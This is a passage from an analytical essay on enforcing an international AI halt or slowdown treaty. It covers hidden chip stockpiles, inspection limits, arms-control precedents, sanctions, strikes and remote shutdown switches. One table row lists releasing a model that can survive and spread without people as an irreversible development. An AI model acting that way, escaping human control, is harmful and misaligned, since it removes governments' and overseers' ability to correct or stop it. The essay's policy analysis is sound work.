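In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wants governments to go further than Plan A and ban researchers from sharing discoveries, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and vice versa. Another points out that if researchers found an extremely efficient method, both governments would learn of it and each could use it in secret. The ban would therefore keep discoveries from small groups, but not from the two states most able to exploit them.

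### How many chips could stay hidden

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A project could spread its chips over many small sites, but training across them is hard. The largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

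Most chips are easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) estimate, in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because there are no reliable records of their sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

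The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. In China, which has roughly two million H100-equivalents, the missed 1.5% would still be 30,000. At 40% utilization, these could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just over three months.

The group nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the earlier formula for a cut in compute implies that the hidden project makes progress about 53 times more slowly. An explosion that would take three months with all the world's research chips would take the hidden project thirteen years.

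The two calculations are compatible because training one frontier model takes far less compute than racing through takeoff. However, the formula is much less reliable for a 200-fold cut than for a tenfold one, and it assumes that the hidden project must make its own discoveries. A hidden project can copy algorithms but not data centres, which is partly why Plan A relies on more chips rather than better algorithms for progress.

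Under Plan A, a hidden project's models would probably be far behind the legal ones, which could help to find the project and defend against it. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody else would be training large models, so a hidden project with 30,000 chips might soon have the most capable AI in the world. A strict halt therefore requires finding more of the hidden chips than a supervised race does.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that either side could be sure of the 98.5% figure. The governments would have to trust each other's first count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and many of the systems that Plan A needs don't exist yet. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the deal needs no trust. But the two sides need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to a race, and they could still have that if the count were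 slightly wrong.

### How the chance could disappear

*The Closing Window* examines which developments would stop governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI agreement, lists fifteen and judges how reversible each one is.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches that need little compute; creating a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread without people |
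| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training on scattered clusters; research limits that fail; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

A treaty limiting AI hardware becomes harder to enforce as chips spread. Even if most chips stay in a few large data centres, the number outside them grows, and that number matters for enforcement even if it is a small share of the total. Governments that expect a ban might also hide chips in advance.

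Inspection would become much harder once a dangerous model existed. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights fit on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, and could no longer ignore clusters of 16 chips.

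Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a directly harmful one. By that definition, governments may already have missed the easiest moment to act. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models didn't obviously do enough AI research to matter, so their draft let people keep running them. METR tentatively concluded that by October 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. A treaty signed now would probably need to limit the use of existing models for AI research, which is much harder to check. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so models with similar abilities could soon be on computers that no treaty covers.

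Barnett finds no clear sign that governments could use to know in advance when it will be too late. He therefore recommends steps that are useful under almost any policy, such as tracking chips, keeping chip factories concentrated in a few countries, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips. These steps cost little compared with a halt, and governments would need most of them for a mild slowdown too.

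### What arms control suggests

Rival powers have accepted strict limits before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Most parts of MIRI's agreement have some precedent of this kind.

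None of the treaties on naval forces, nuclear weapons or blinding lasers is a clear precedent for major powers giving up a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The naval powers kept large fleets, and the nuclear powers kept thousands of warheads. The ban on blinding laser weapons came before armies had used them widely, but armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage has no substitute for it.

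Supporters can answer that a country gains no advantage from a superintelligence that would destroy it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that nobody could control superintelligence, each would have a reason not to build it, whatever the other did. But this makes the treaty depend on what leaders believe about a danger that experts dispute. A leader who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a rival might be cheating, could still decide to race.

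Treaties also break down. The United States left a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended the last treaty in the START series in 2023, and it expired in 2026. By Alexander's count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In the worst precedent for hidden projects, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. That convention had no inspections, so the case shows the danger of omitting them more than the limits of inspections themselves.

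### North Korea and other determined states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept some countries from building nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built them. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, and it has kept its weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

Four failures out of almost two hundred countries is a fairly good result for nuclear weapons, but a single failure could be enough to make an agreement on superintelligence pointless. MIRI's draft includes a rule intended to prevent countries from leaving the way North Korea did. A country that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. But a government that has decided to race has little reason to comply, and with 10,000 chips it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run before the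 notice period ended.

MIRI replies that a coalition can act without every country if it controls the chips. North Korea could build a nuclear bomb largely with its own materials and factories, but it couldn't build an advanced AI chip without ASML's machines, a foundry like TSMC's and memory from one of three Korean and American companies. If the United States, China and their allies refused to sell, a country outside the coalition would have only the chips it already owned or could smuggle, and these would wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research abroad, and offer countries that joined access to supervised computing.

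This reply is convincing for most countries, but many governments could afford 10,000 H100s, which would have cost about $300 million in 2025, if smugglers could deliver them. MIRI also admits that a country outside the coalition could eventually overcome a shortage of chips with better algorithms, though it expects this to take many years. Such a project would need a small number of very skilled people, and its slow pace would give the coalition time to notice it.

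The reply doesn't work if the determined state is the United States or China. Each has its own frontier developers and a large stock of chips, and China is building its own supply chain, so nobody else could deny either of them what it needs. Keeping chips from small countries is therefore the easier part of the problem. An agreement between the two largest powers depends on whether each can detect a large hidden project by the other, and whether each would rather keep the deal than respond by cheating too.

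Time is also short. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route, from joint promises about the use of AI to exchanges of information, tests of inspection methods and finally limits. Arms control has usually taken years to go through such stages. Under the shorter forecasts described earlier, AI would be doing all the research before negotiators finished.

### Sanctions and force

Under MIRI's draft, other countries would first respond to a violation with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or immediately in an emergency, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Governments have done similar things to Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer program, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear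 sites in June 2025.

Sanctions take time to work, and a country can decide to endure them, as North Korea did. They would be particularly weak against the United States or China, which can each veto action by the Security Council and trade too much with other countries to be cut off cheaply. A government under sanctions might also conclude that it had nothing left to lose by racing.

An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. The treaty's members would agree not to retaliate against justified strikes, but a member under attack might break that promise, and a country outside the treaty would not have made it. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside the agreement as dangerous as a massive nuclear exchange, so they accept that some risk of war may be worth taking.

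Whether a strike on a suspected hidden project is worth the risk depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that a hidden project would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, but the attacker is only 25% sure the project exists. The expected danger is then 5%, so a strike that carries a 5% risk of nuclear war gains nothing even if it is certain to succeed. Governments have misjudged such evidence before, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

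A strike also might not succeed. Bombs can destroy chips, but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. After one attack, other governments would have good reason to bury their data centres or split them up, which would make inspections harder.

A powerful country could also use the rules as an excuse to damage a rival's economy. The draft forbids this and has the Executive Council review each action. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike.

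Scher and colleagues mention ways to rely less on force. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or put important data centres in third countries. New chips could also stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission. These measures would work much faster than sanctions without killing anyone, but secure switches and chip locks would take years to develop. Both governments would also have to accept that a rival could shut down a large part of their economy during an unrelated dispute.
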